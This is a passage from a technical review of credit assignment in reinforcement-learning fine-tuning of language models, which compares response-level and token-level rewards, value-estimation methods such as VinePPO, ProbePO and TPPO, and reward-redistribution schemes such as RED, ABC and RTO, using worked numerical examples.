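where α is the learning rate, b is the baseline and e(t) is the derivative of the log-probability at step t. With tokens as the steps, this is a shared advantage. RLOO's update for a single response has the same form. Williams needed no assumption about rewards for individual steps, because in his set-up the final reward was the whole goal.

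Step 3 of the theorem is also familiar, though it usually runs in the opposite direction. Shen and colleagues start from the total reward and remove the rewards that came before each token, since a token cannot affect what has already happened. They show that those earlier rewards contribute zero on average, so removing them only reduces the variance. He and colleagues put the same rewards back in, because a scorer that reports only a total provides no way to separate them.

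A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion as the theorem. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) defines two decision processes as return-equivalent if they differ only in how they distribute rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the total reward is also the same for every episode. A process that gives rewards r₁ to r_T along the way is strictly return-equivalent to one that gives their sum at the end. J is therefore the same function of the parameters in both processes, so its gradient is also the same.

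Arjona-Medina and colleagues drew a very different practical lesson from this equivalence. They prove that moving rewards within an episode does not change which policies are best, and infer that a designer may choose whichever arrangement is quickest to learn from. A single reward at the end is a poor choice by that standard. They prove that in temporal-difference learning, which bootstraps by updating each step's value estimate from the next step's, the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay. The ideal arrangement rewards each action immediately for the change it makes to the expected return, so the expected future reward is always zero. Adding an approximation of this arrangement to PPO improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in those with delayed rewards. The exponential result doesn't apply to RLOO or ReMax, which do no bootstrapping, but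 it shows that arrangements with the same best policies can differ greatly in how quickly they are learned from.

Qi and colleagues take the response-level view beyond the gradient, which describes only very small changes to a model. They compare any two models and express the exact difference in their average reward through R(y) and the policy ratios ρₜ of the tokens. The main term is the average of

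R(y) Σₜ (ρₜ − 1)

over responses from the old model. A correction accounts for changes at several tokens acting together. Take a response with two even choices that earns 1 only if both are right, and an update that raises the probability of each right choice from 0.5 to 0.6. The average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.36. The main term accounts for 0.10 of the rise and the correction for the other 0.01. No token rewards enter the calculation at any point.

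The Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem therefore contains little new mathematics. Its contribution is to separate two claims that papers on critic-free training had tended to conflate: that intermediate tokens have no rewards, and that a training program may proceed as if they had none. The first is a claim about language and is open to doubt. He et al. show that the second can hold when the first is false, so a defender of RLOO no longer has to maintain that every token before the last has zero reward.

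### A response with two choices

A small example shows what the theorem guarantees and how much still depends on the baseline. A response has two tokens, A or B followed by C or D, and the model is equally likely to choose either option at each step. A and C each have a true reward of 1, and B and D each have 0. The scorer reports only the total, which is 2 for AC, 1 for AD or BC, and 0 for BD.

A single logit controls each choice. Raising the second logit makes C more probable and D less so. When C and D are equally likely, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to this logit is +0.5 if the model chose C and −0.5 if it chose D. The gradient estimate from one response is this derivative times the weight on the token.

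| Weight on the second token | AC | AD | BC | BD | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| The total | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| The total minus the prompt's average of 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| The total minus the prefix value (1.5 after A, 0.5 after B) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

All four weights give an average of 0.25, as the theorem requires. Weighting by the bare total gives five times the variance of weighting by the token's own reward, because the total also varies with the first choice. For the response AD, the estimate is −0.5, which makes D more probable even though the reward came entirely from A.

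Subtracting the prompt's average reward, as GRPO and RLOO do approximately, brings the variance back down to 0.0625. The table shows the same variance for the token's own reward without a baseline. Subtracting that reward's average of 0.5 reduces its variance to zero, so token rewards remain less noisy when both methods use equally simple baselines. The total reward matches this only when the baseline is the value of the prefix, which includes the first token's reward and cancels it exactly. PPO's critic estimates this baseline at λ = 1, so an accurate critic can make up for the missing token rewards at this position.

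Token rewards alone don't reduce the variance for the first logit, because at the first token the reward still to come equals the total reward. The best baseline is the prompt's average reward, and the variance stays at 0.0625 because the second choice is random. Removing that variance requires bootstrapping, which replaces the observed second reward with a prediction.

Step 3 also requires a token's reward to be settled by the time the model has written that token. Some methods assign rewards in hindsight. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one, IRCR, that spreads the final return evenly over all the steps. In the example, each token would receive half of the total. The totals match, so the best policies are the same as before. But the first token's share now depends on the second token, so dropping that share from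 the second token's weight changes the average gradient. An algorithm that credited each token only with rewards from that point on would weight the second token by half the total, and its average gradient would be 0.125 instead of 0.25. Using the full total would still give 0.25, so the response-level weight is safer in this case.

The rule for baselines is just as strict. *ResT* (2025), which studies training for tool use, correctly proves that a baseline averages out if it depends only on earlier tokens. But the proof then subtracts the sum of the baselines for all positions from the reward at every position. With the baselines from the example (1 for the first token and the prefix value for the second), the first token's weight would become r₂ − 1.5. Its own reward would cancel out, and the average gradient for its logit would be 0 instead of 0.25. The error is harmless in *ResT* because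 the proof later sets every baseline to zero.

### How far the theorem reaches

The argument depends most on the assumption that the score equals the sum of the true token rewards, which verifiers often violate. Suppose A is a sound reasoning step, B is a faulty one, and the verifier checks only the second token. AC and BC now both score 1. The average gradient for the first logit is 0, whereas the true rewards would give 0.25, and more samples don't remove the difference. This doesn't matter if only the final answer counts, because B is then as good as A, but if the goal is sound reasoning, the model is being trained on the wrong objective.

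He and colleagues recognise that a mathematical solution can contain wrong steps and still reach the right answer. (They say that in code, by contrast, every token matters to the result, though comments and unused functions seem to be exceptions.) They propose adding any available information about the steps to the response-level reward and treating the training algorithm as a black box. A detector that finds a faulty step would lower the score of the whole response without having to give the algorithm the step's location. The score would then match the goal again, but only if such a detector exists.

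He and colleagues suspect that when a method with token rewards beats one that uses only the final answer, the main cause is the extra information in the rewards, and knowing its exact position matters less. They call for experiments to test this. A simple control would be to add up the same token rewards and give the total as one reward at the end of the response. Both versions have the same average gradient under the theorem's conditions, so any remaining gap in performance would have to come from noise or from the parts of the algorithm that depart from the formula.

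They state their main result more strongly than their proof supports. From Corollary 1 they conclude that GRPO, ReMax and RLOO have "the capability of token-level modeling". By their definition, this means only that the gradient estimate is unbiased with respect to the unknown token rewards. Most readers would take the phrase to mean that the algorithms distinguish between the tokens of a response, but these three do not.

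Unbiasedness alone is also a very weak requirement. A program that added 1,000 to each response's score or subtracted 1,000 from it, depending on a coin toss, would still have an unbiased gradient estimate because the changes cancel on average, but it would learn almost nothing. A less artificial case is a response with 500 choices like the two in the example. With the prompt's average as the baseline, the gradient for the last logit still averages 0.25, but its variance is about 31. An estimate that was always exactly 0.25 would be no less biased. Williams was more careful about his own theorem and wrote that his analytical results offered no basis for comparing different baselines.

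He and colleagues do think the algorithms differ, but their explanation conflicts with their corollary. They describe GRPO, ReMax and RLOO as training towards an "approximate goal", and PPO and TRePO as training towards the exact one. Their exact weight is the average score of responses that share the text up to token t, and their approximate weight is the score of one such response. The two are equal when averaged over many responses. In the two-token example, the exact weight on the first token is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, which gives an average gradient of 0.25 for the first logit, the same as the plain total gives. The exact weight lowers the variance from 0.3125 to 0.25 without a baseline, which is an advantage, but the goal is identical. If anything, PPO is less exact, because with λ below 1 its critic's errors enter the average gradient, as He and colleagues note when they discuss inaccurate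 critics early in training.

Unlike the theorem about averages, the prediction that PPO and TRePO will outperform the other methods needs experimental support. He and colleagues ran no experiments and leave the testing of TRePO to future work. They rely on results from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which compared PPO and DPO on dialogue and competitive programming. On dialogue, PPO's responses beat the dataset's preferred ones 57 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for DPO's. On the programming problems, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2 per cent of the test set after supervised training, 22.4 per cent after PPO and none after DPO. An iterative form of DPO, which trains on fresh responses from the model, reached 3.2 per cent. He and colleagues attribute the difference in programming to PPO's more efficient use of token-level information.

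DPO and PPO differ in their loss, their training data and whether they use a critic, and any of these could explain the gap in that comparison. A fall from 15.2 per cent to zero also looks more like a breakdown in training than the effect of noisy credit. Noisy credit would slow a model's progress, but there is no obvious reason it would erase what the model could already do.

The results of Ahmadian and colleagues don't fit the explanation well. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better than DPO, DPO beat PPO by 9.8 points with Pythia and 29.9 with Llama, so the order of the two methods seems to depend heavily on how well each was tuned. RLOO beat both in every setting. RLOO gives all the tokens in a response the same weight, and He and colleagues class DPO's underlying objective with RLOO's. If equal weighting made DPO worse than PPO, RLOO should have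 done worse than PPO too.

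## The view that tokens need their own value estimates

Researchers who want token values accept that one score at the end of a response defines the goal and gives the right gradient on average, but they object that this gradient is noisy. When all tokens share one advantage, each token's weight depends on the rest of the response as well as on the token itself. Estimating how much each token changed the chance of success can remove much of that noise without changing the average gradient or requiring token rewards.

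### How token advantages add up to the final reward

Under the zero-reward assumption, each token's exact advantage is the change in value across it, with the final reward R taking the place of the value after the last token. In the sum over a response, every value except the first cancels:

Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) = R − V(s₁)

where s₁ is the prompt alone. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ProbePO*, build their method on this identity, and so do Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*. In the percentage example, the prompt has a value of 0.6. A response that picks 0.15 and then writes 12 has advantages of 0, +0.3 and +0.1, which add up to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A response that picks 0.15 and then gets the answer wrong has advantages of 0, +0.3 and −0.9, which add up to −0.6.

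If the baseline is the true value of the prompt, the right-hand side is also the shared advantage, so each token receives the sum of all the advantages in its response. The earlier tokens' advantages depend only on the text before the token, so their effect averages out, as a baseline's does. The later tokens' advantages average zero, because each compares a choice with the model's average choice. On average only the token's own advantage remains, but in any single response the other tokens' advantages are noise.

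The average squared weight is a rough measure of this noise. For the three choices in the percentage example, it comes to:

| Weight on each token | Opening words | Multiplier | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Reward minus the exact prefix value (λ = 1) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Exact token advantage (λ = 0) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

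The total in the bottom row equals the variance of the reward. This holds for any task with a single final reward, because the advantages of different tokens are uncorrelated. A shared advantage multiplies that variance by the number of tokens. In a 500-token response whose outcome becomes clear at an even pace, the three totals would be 500, about 250 and 1 times the variance of the reward. A perfect critic used only as a baseline would therefore halve the noise, and the rest of the reduction would come from using predictions in place of later rewards. These ratios ignore differences in the size of the tokens' gradient terms and assume exact values, which no method has.

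### Theorem 2 and TRePO

Despite the title of their paper, He and colleagues also argue for prefix values. Their Theorem 2 takes the weight from the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem and subtracts a baseline that changes from token to token:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ( E[R | sₜ, aₜ] − E[R | sₜ] ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The first inner average is the weight from that theorem and the second is the prefix value, so their difference is the token's exact advantage.

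He and colleagues call this baseline "near-optimal". To derive it, they write X₁ for the average score after a token and X₂ for the token's gradient term, and look for the number b that minimizes the variance of (X₁ − b)X₂. The answer is Cov(X₁X₂, X₂)/Var(X₂). Since X₂ averages zero, this simplifies to

b = E[X₁X₂²] / E[X₂²]

which is an average of the scores weighted by the squared size of the gradient term. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of weighting for whole responses.

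To get from there to the plain average, the proof assumes that X₁ and X₂ are independent (the text says "dependent", evidently a slip). Strict independence would make the gradient zero, but the proof only needs the score to be uncorrelated with the squared gradient term. This holds for two equally likely tokens, because their gradient terms are the same size. It often fails for tokens with very different probabilities, because an unlikely token has a larger gradient term.

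The percentage example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a single logit controls whether the model chooses the multiplier 0.15, with probability ⅔, or 1.5, with probability ⅓. The derivative of the log-probability is ⅓ for the first and −⅔ for the second. The prefix value is 0.6, but the best baseline is 0.3.

| Baseline | Estimate after 0.15 | Estimate after 1.5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
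| None | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Prefix value, 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Exact optimum, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Here the "near-optimal" baseline does no better than no baseline. The prefix value is still a sensible default, because it is easier to estimate than the exact optimum and protects against rewards that are all large and positive. But the theorem does not show that the prefix value is close to the best choice.

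TRePO (token-reinforced policy optimization) turns the formula into an algorithm:

1. The program picks some positions in each response, either at random or to suit the task.
2. At each position it feeds the text so far back to the model and samples several continuations. It starts with greedy decoding and then raises the sampling temperature to get more variety.
3. It averages the scores of the continuations to estimate the value at each position, and computes the change from one position to the next.
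4. It fills in the tokens between these positions by linear interpolation and trains the model with PPO's clipped objective.

Two of the shortcuts bias the estimates. Sampling at low temperatures measures the value of a more predictable model than the one being trained. The averaging rule pools the continuations from one position with those from all later positions. The later ones already contain the token being judged, so the baseline depends on that token. With ten positions and equal numbers of continuations from each, the estimated change across the first interval is on average a tenth of its true size, and the estimated change across the last interval is half. Without experiments, it is unclear how much either problem would hurt.

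### Continuations in place of a critic

The central idea of TRePO already had experimental support. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025; first released in 2024) replaced PPO's critic with value estimates from sampled continuations. He et al., who proposed TRePO, regard VinePPO as the same algorithm, limited by the zero-reward assumption. By their own theorem, however, that assumption does not change the average gradient.

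A language model can resume from any partial response, whereas most simulators can restart only from the beginning. VinePPO uses this to estimate the value at each boundary between reasoning steps, by sampling nine continuations and averaging their scores. Each token's advantage is the change in estimated value across its step. VinePPO trains only on the original responses, not on these continuations. Even one continuation gives an unbiased estimate, and more continuations reduce the noise.

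Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on competition problems from MATH and school word problems from GSM8K. They tuned the settings for PPO, reused them for VinePPO, and trained on 64 responses per question with both methods. The two runs therefore differed only in their value estimates.

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked PPO's critic against true values estimated from 256 continuations per prefix. The critic looked well trained by the usual measure, with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, but for most of training it was near chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps. Both results can hold because a critic can predict rewards well by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, without identifying which step helps. Its errors also grew towards the end of the response. They suspect that the critic relies on memorization for the opening steps,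 which resemble its training data, and fails to generalize to the more varied later ones.

The continuation estimates were much better than the critic's. Throughout training, between 70 and 90 per cent of them fell within 0.05 of the reference value, while the critic started low and reached 65 per cent. But these percentages make the continuation estimates look more precise than they are. With nine continuations, no estimate can fall within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of the accurate estimates must therefore come from prefixes where the outcome was nearly certain. In the middle range, where the next step could matter most, a single estimate has a standard error of up to 0.17.

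VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy on both datasets with both models, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and its lead was larger on the harder problems in MATH. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7B model and up to five times as long for the 1.1B model, but VinePPO learned fast enough to match PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of PPO's training time with the 7B model and a third with the 1.1B model. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations went from one to three to nine. VinePPO also avoids storing and training a critic, which takes 112 GB of memory for a 7B model.

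Much of VinePPO's sampling goes to steps that make no difference, because most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success. ProbePO samples only where a measurement seems likely to be informative. It generates eight responses per prompt and allows 40 continuations among them, enough for five checkpoints with eight continuations each. To choose the checkpoints, it ranks step boundaries by how uncertain the model was about the next few tokens. It then pulls each estimate towards the group's average reward, giving that average the same weight as four extra continuations. Finally, it adds the differences between checkpoints to GRPO's advantage, shifted so that the average weight within each response stays the same.

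Hu and colleagues tested this on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | GRPO | VinePPO | ProbePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT | 17.62 | 17.31 | 19.34 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.49 | Not run | 48.37 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.26 | Not run | 41.11 |

The VinePPO run took 944 GPU-hours and sampled about 27,000 continuations per update, while the ProbePO run took 231 GPU-hours and sampled at most 2,560. The comparison with GRPO is less favourable to VinePPO than the original paper's results. VinePPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on MATH-500, a subset of MATH (43.69 against 42.55 per cent), but slightly lower on average, and it used much more compute. Kazemnejad and colleagues reported 46.0 per cent on MATH-500, but Hu and colleagues used a stricter grader, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

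Since continuations take time, a fair test should give GRPO the same total training time. With about 11 hours of training each on Qwen3-4B-Base, ProbePO averaged 41.03 per cent and GRPO 39.08. This shows that the measurements helped more than additional GRPO training, but not whether GRPO would have caught up by using the time for larger groups.

Ablations suggest that the precision of the estimates matters as much as where the checkpoints are placed. On MATH-500, placing the checkpoints at random lowered the score by 2.29 points, and using the raw averages without pulling them towards the group's reward lowered it by 3.17. Pulling the averages adds bias, but in this setting the reduction in noise outweighed it.

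### Values without extra continuations

Other designs try to get token values from the responses that the program has already sampled. Two of them treat each token as evidence about the outcome. With a reward of 0 or 1, the value is the probability of success, and Bayes' rule gives its change:

odds after the token = odds before × P(token | success) / P(token | failure)

In the percentage example, the odds before the multiplier are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Every successful response contains 0.15, but only one failed response in six does, so the ratio is 6. Multiplying the odds by 6 raises them to 9, and the value becomes 0.9.

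OPPO (oracle-prompted policy optimization) estimates this ratio by scoring each token twice, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without. A token that is more probable with the answer in the prompt counts as evidence of success. OPPO starts from the group's success rate and multiplies it by the ratio for each successive token in the response. This requires one extra pass through the model and no new sampling.

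The method approximates both parts of the ratio. It assumes that a model that has seen the answer writes the way the ordinary model does when it succeeds. It uses the token's ordinary probability in place of its probability in failed responses. In the percentage example, even with a perfect estimate of the token's probability in successful responses, the ratio would be 1 / ⅔ = 1.5 instead of 6. The value would rise to 0.69, and the token 0.15 would get an advantage of +0.09 instead of +0.3.

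Li and colleagues also force the sign of each token's advantage to match the result of the whole response, before a final normalization. A good step in a failed response is then penalized, as in GRPO, and only the size of the advantage varies from token to token. The advantages no longer add up to R − V(s₁), and the average gradient changes. But without this rule, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 49.5 to 43.0 per cent, below GRPO's 46.4. Exact advantages would not need such a correction. In the runs without the rule, the ratios became extreme for text that merely resembled the answer, which suggests that OPPO's estimates are too unreliable to set the direction of an update.

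With the rule in place, OPPO beat GRPO on all seven benchmarks with both base models. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 72.8 to 76.0 per cent. The gap was 0.7 points for responses of up to 256 tokens and 10.8 points for those over 1,024. This fits the argument that a shared advantage gets noisier as responses get longer, but if the OPPO and GRPO models write responses of different lengths, their length groups may contain different problems.

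*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to redesign the critic. PPO's critic predicts the value of each prefix separately. The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds these up along the response, and converts the total from log-odds into a probability. It learns from the same final rewards as an ordinary critic, without seeing the answer.

Wang and colleagues were motivated by the poor performance of PPO's critic. They used continuations to estimate whether the value rose or fell between points in a response, and checked whether the critic predicted the same direction. It agreed with the estimates 50.34 per cent of the time early in training and 45.91 per cent at the end, so it was no better than chance after training. In one response, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.99 when the model made a false claim, while the critic predicted a slight rise.

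TPPO scored 7.0 points higher than PPO on mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points higher with Qwen3-8B-Base, but the reason for these gains is less certain. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed model, the new critic predicted the direction of changes in value correctly 52.71 per cent of the time, compared with 50.70 per cent for an ordinary critic trained on the same loss. When they counted only the changes that stood out from the sampling noise, the new critic reached 53.94 per cent. Such a small improvement seems unlikely to explain a gain of seven or eight points in accuracy, so the new critic may help in some other way, such as by better predicting the overall level of the value.

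A critic can also use information that the model doesn't have. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the critic a reference answer or the other responses in the group. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the extra information doesn't depend on the token being judged. The critic can therefore use a fixed answer but not the final reward of the response. RLOO's baseline can be described in the same way, as an untrained critic's prediction based only on the rewards of the other responses.

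Venkatraman and colleagues compared a critic given extra information with an ordinary one in four experiments on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In Sudoku, where the model fills in one cell per turn, the critic was given the solved grid. In a task that involved predicting what programs do, it was given three other responses and their rewards. The other two experiments used a mixture of puzzles, one with groups of one response and the other with groups of eight, and gave the critic the correct answer. The better-informed critic produced the highest training rewards in all four experiments, with the largest gain in Sudoku. On the program-prediction task, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than a plain group average, so a critic helped there only when it had the extra information. These results come from two or three runs per method and measure rewards during training.

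### Disagreement over lambda

These methods differ in how much they rely on value estimates to weight each token. VinePPO credits each step with the change in estimated value, which is PPO's formula at λ = 0 with steps in place of tokens. Venkatraman et al. set λ to 1 and advise against lower values because a lower λ lets the critic's errors bias the gradient. He et al. note that practitioners usually choose 0.9 to 0.95, and say these values give the update more information than the final reward alone.

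Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates come from different sources. The average reward of several continuations is an unbiased estimate of the value, so VinePPO can rely on it completely and accept some noise. If a step leaves the value unchanged at V, the difference between two averages of nine continuations has variance 2/9 × V(1 − V). The final reward minus a perfect prediction has variance V(1 − V), which is 4.5 times as large.

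A learned critic has no such guarantee, and the TPPO results are a strong reason for caution. At λ = 0, a critic that predicts the wrong direction half the time would give many good steps a negative weight. A high λ avoids this but also limits the benefit of a good critic. The case for token values is therefore strongest when the estimates are accurate enough to use at a low λ, and ordinary PPO critics were not that accurate in these tests.

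### Noise in the measurements

Continuation-based credit assumes that feeding a partial response back to the model restores the state from which the model originally continued. Even with identical text, the computation may differ, because an inference server can add numbers in a different order when it processes a prefix in one pass than when it generates the tokens one by one. The order can also depend on which other requests the server is processing. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the outcome of a close choice between two tokens, and with it the rest of the response.

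Errors of this kind would not overturn the argument for value estimates if they averaged zero. They would make each token's weight noisier without shifting the average gradient, and training combines the weights of many thousands of tokens. But the errors have to average zero for each possible token after each prefix. If they raised the weights of common tokens and lowered those of rare ones, they could cancel in the overall average and still push the model toward common tokens. Extra continuations may not reduce the error, because all the continuations from one replay could share the same one.

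Noise in the estimates, whatever its source, does more damage to claims about individual tokens than to training. Hu and colleagues show a correct response in which the model went off track and then recovered. ProbePO gave its three segments weights of +0.34, −0.41 and +0.72. When they raised the number of continuations per checkpoint from 8 to 32, the weights became +0.41, −0.10 and +0.53. The segments kept the same ranking, but better sampling alone shrank the penalty for the detour by three-quarters. A diagram of which step "caused" a success can therefore be quite wrong even if training on the same estimates works well.

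Noise also affects the evidence against PPO's critic, since VinePPO and TPPO both used continuations as the reference, and no critic can always agree with a noisy reference. But the noise probably doesn't explain the poor results, because when Wang and colleagues excluded the noisiest comparisons, ordinary critics still predicted only about 51 per cent of the directions correctly.

If an agent has edited a file or sent a message, the program has to undo those actions as well as restore the text before it can sample a fair continuation. Undoing them may be impossible on a live website.

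## The view that tokens need their own rewards

Value estimates leave the single final reward in place. Other researchers change the reward itself so that each token gets its own. They argue that one score for a whole response doesn't show which words earned it. In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. It answers "Yes" and then repeats the claim in a full sentence, and a reward model scores the response at 0.8. "Yes" largely decides that score, but it gets no reward if the whole score is assigned to the end marker.

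Training still reinforces "Yes", but every other token gets the same return of 0.8, and a critic has to learn from many responses that the first word determined the outcome. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) see a mismatch between this setup and PPO, which was designed for problems with a reward at each step. Learning is usually harder when rewards are rare. With token rewards, the signal would come right after the choice that caused it.

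People can supply token rewards by hand. *SCAR* (2025) cites earlier work in which annotators rated short spans of text, and models trained on these ratings did better than models trained on ratings of whole responses. These labels are expensive, so most methods take token rewards from a model that has learned only from response-level labels. This assumes that such a model can give "rich and reliable feedback" on an unfinished response, which He et al. call the partial-reward assumption and consider largely heuristic.

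The preference model that Zhong and colleagues use shows why one might doubt it. It sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at

σ( Σₜ rₜ(response 1) − Σₜ rₜ(response 2) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the sums matter. Moving 0.3 of reward from the fifth token to the fortieth leaves the predicted preference unchanged, so a single comparison says nothing about how to divide the total. The division has to come from the design of the model and from what it learns across many responses that share words or steps.

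### Dividing the reward model's score

Attention Based Credit (ABC), from Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the score by attention. A reward model is usually a transformer, a network that computes how strongly each position draws on every other position. ABC reads these attention weights from the last layer at the moment the model produces its score, averages them over the layer's attention heads, and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. Token t then earns

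rₜ = αₜ × R

where αₜ is its attention weight and R is the score. A setting β mixes this with the usual reward at the end, so the total stays at R. The method needs almost no extra computation, but the reward model and the model in training must split text into the same tokens. Attention is also never negative. If a response has a good half and a bad half, every token in both halves earns a reward of the same sign.

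RED (reward redistribution) can assign both signs. It runs the reward model's scoring layer at every position and pays each token the change in the score:

rₜ = R(x, y₁…yₜ) − R(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the reward model gives 0.1 to the prompt alone, and then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 as the model adds three tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the token | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
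| Score after the token | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| RED reward | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| RED return from this token on | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Return under the zero-reward assumption | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the three rewards add up to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With attention weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, ABC would assign rewards of 0.18, 0.27 and 0.45. The second token would then get more than the first, even though it lowered the score.

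RED scores partial responses with a reward model that was trained only to compare finished ones. Nothing in the training loss makes the score of half a sentence meaningful. A low prefix score may mean that the text is bad or just that it is incomplete.

*SCAR* criticizes attention weights as a heuristic proxy for importance and uses Shapley values from game theory instead. A segment's Shapley value is the change in score when that segment is added, averaged over all the orders in which the segments could be added. RED measures this change in only one order, from left to right.

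### Rewards from a log-probability ratio

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method of Zhong and colleagues, first trains a copy of the model with DPO on preference pairs. It then uses that copy to pay the tokens that another model writes during PPO training:

rₜ = β log( π_DPO(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) )

where π_ref is the reference model and β is a scale. If preference training raised a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the token earns β × 0.69. If it lowered the probability from 0.3 to 0.15, the token earns −β × 0.69.

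In principle, this formula determines how to divide the total. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one at every position, so the probabilities of all complete responses determine those of the individual tokens. In practice, the DPO model is trained on a limited set of pairs and has to generalize.

RTO's reward also has the same form as the KL penalty, which usually subtracts β log(π/π_ref) at each token. If the two coefficients are equal, the reference model cancels and the sum is β log(π_DPO/π), which penalizes drifting away from the DPO model. RTO's token rewards then teach the model to imitate a second model that has already learned from the preference data.

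PRIME (process reinforcement through implicit rewards) trains a similar ratio during reinforcement learning. Its reward network φ starts as a copy of the model, and a verifier labels each sampled response as correct (l = 1) or incorrect (l = 0). The network scores a response as r_φ = β log(π_φ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), the sum of the response's token rewards. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the label and σ(r_φ). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME as updating the network on the same batch as the model and combining the token rewards with the verifier's outcome reward, using a leave-one-out baseline.

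The update to PRIME's reward network is

β (l − σ(r_φ)) Σₜ ∇log π_φ(aₜ | sₜ)

The factor in front of the sum is the same for every token, so the reward network learns from a shared weight, as a model trained with RLOO does. It can distinguish good tokens from bad ones only because good tokens appear more often in correct responses. PRIME therefore moves the credit assignment problem into a second network. This could still help, because the network accumulates evidence over many batches, while a group baseline uses only the current responses to one prompt.

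### Reweighting by influence on the answer

In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) keep the reward unchanged but adjust GRPO's shared advantage A for each token. Their method, OAR, multiplies A by a weight wₜ that depends on how much the token influences the final answer.

1. In the more accurate version, OAR-P, the program replaces one token at a time with a padding token.
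2. It measures how far this shifts the model's probabilities for the final answer, as a KL divergence. A large shift means high influence.
3. It rescales these influence scores to run from 0 to 1 within each response.
4. It shrinks the weights of tokens below a threshold and raises those above it, by up to a factor of three in the main experiments.
5. It rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the response.

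Step 1 takes one forward pass per token. OAR-G, a version that uses less compute, adds small random noise to all the token representations at once and estimates each token's influence from a single backward pass.

The weights are never negative, so OAR cannot reward a good step in a failed response. If the model chose the right method and then made an arithmetic mistake, the method probably influenced the answer strongly, so OAR penalizes it more than GRPO would. A token can also influence the answer strongly without having a large advantage. When a model copies its result into the line "The answer is 12", masking the first 12 may well change the answer, but the model was almost certain to write that 12. The extra weight does little harm there, because the gradient term of a near-certain token is close to zero.

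*How Does Reasoning Flow?* ranks tokens by how much attention passes through them on the way from question to answer. Its masking test shows a similar gap. On GSM8K, blocking the top 20 per cent of tokens changed the answer in 45.9 per cent of cases, against 29.5 per cent for random tokens. Blocking the top tokens changed whether the answer was correct in only 14.9 per cent of cases. Many of these tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated variable names, which carry information forward but may not have been important choices.

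### Which schemes keep the best policy

Extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell recall a simulated cyclist that earned a reward for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away. It learned to ride in circles. They proved that an extra reward is safe if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after an action, γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero after the end, the extra rewards for a whole response add up to −Φ(prompt). The model cannot change this number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A cyclist that rides in a circle gains as much as it loses.

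RED fits this form, with the prefix score as the potential. In the example, the original rewards are 0, 0 and 0.9, and the extra rewards are 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Adding them gives RED's rewards of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.6. The extra rewards don't change which policy is best, even if the prefix scores are meaningless.

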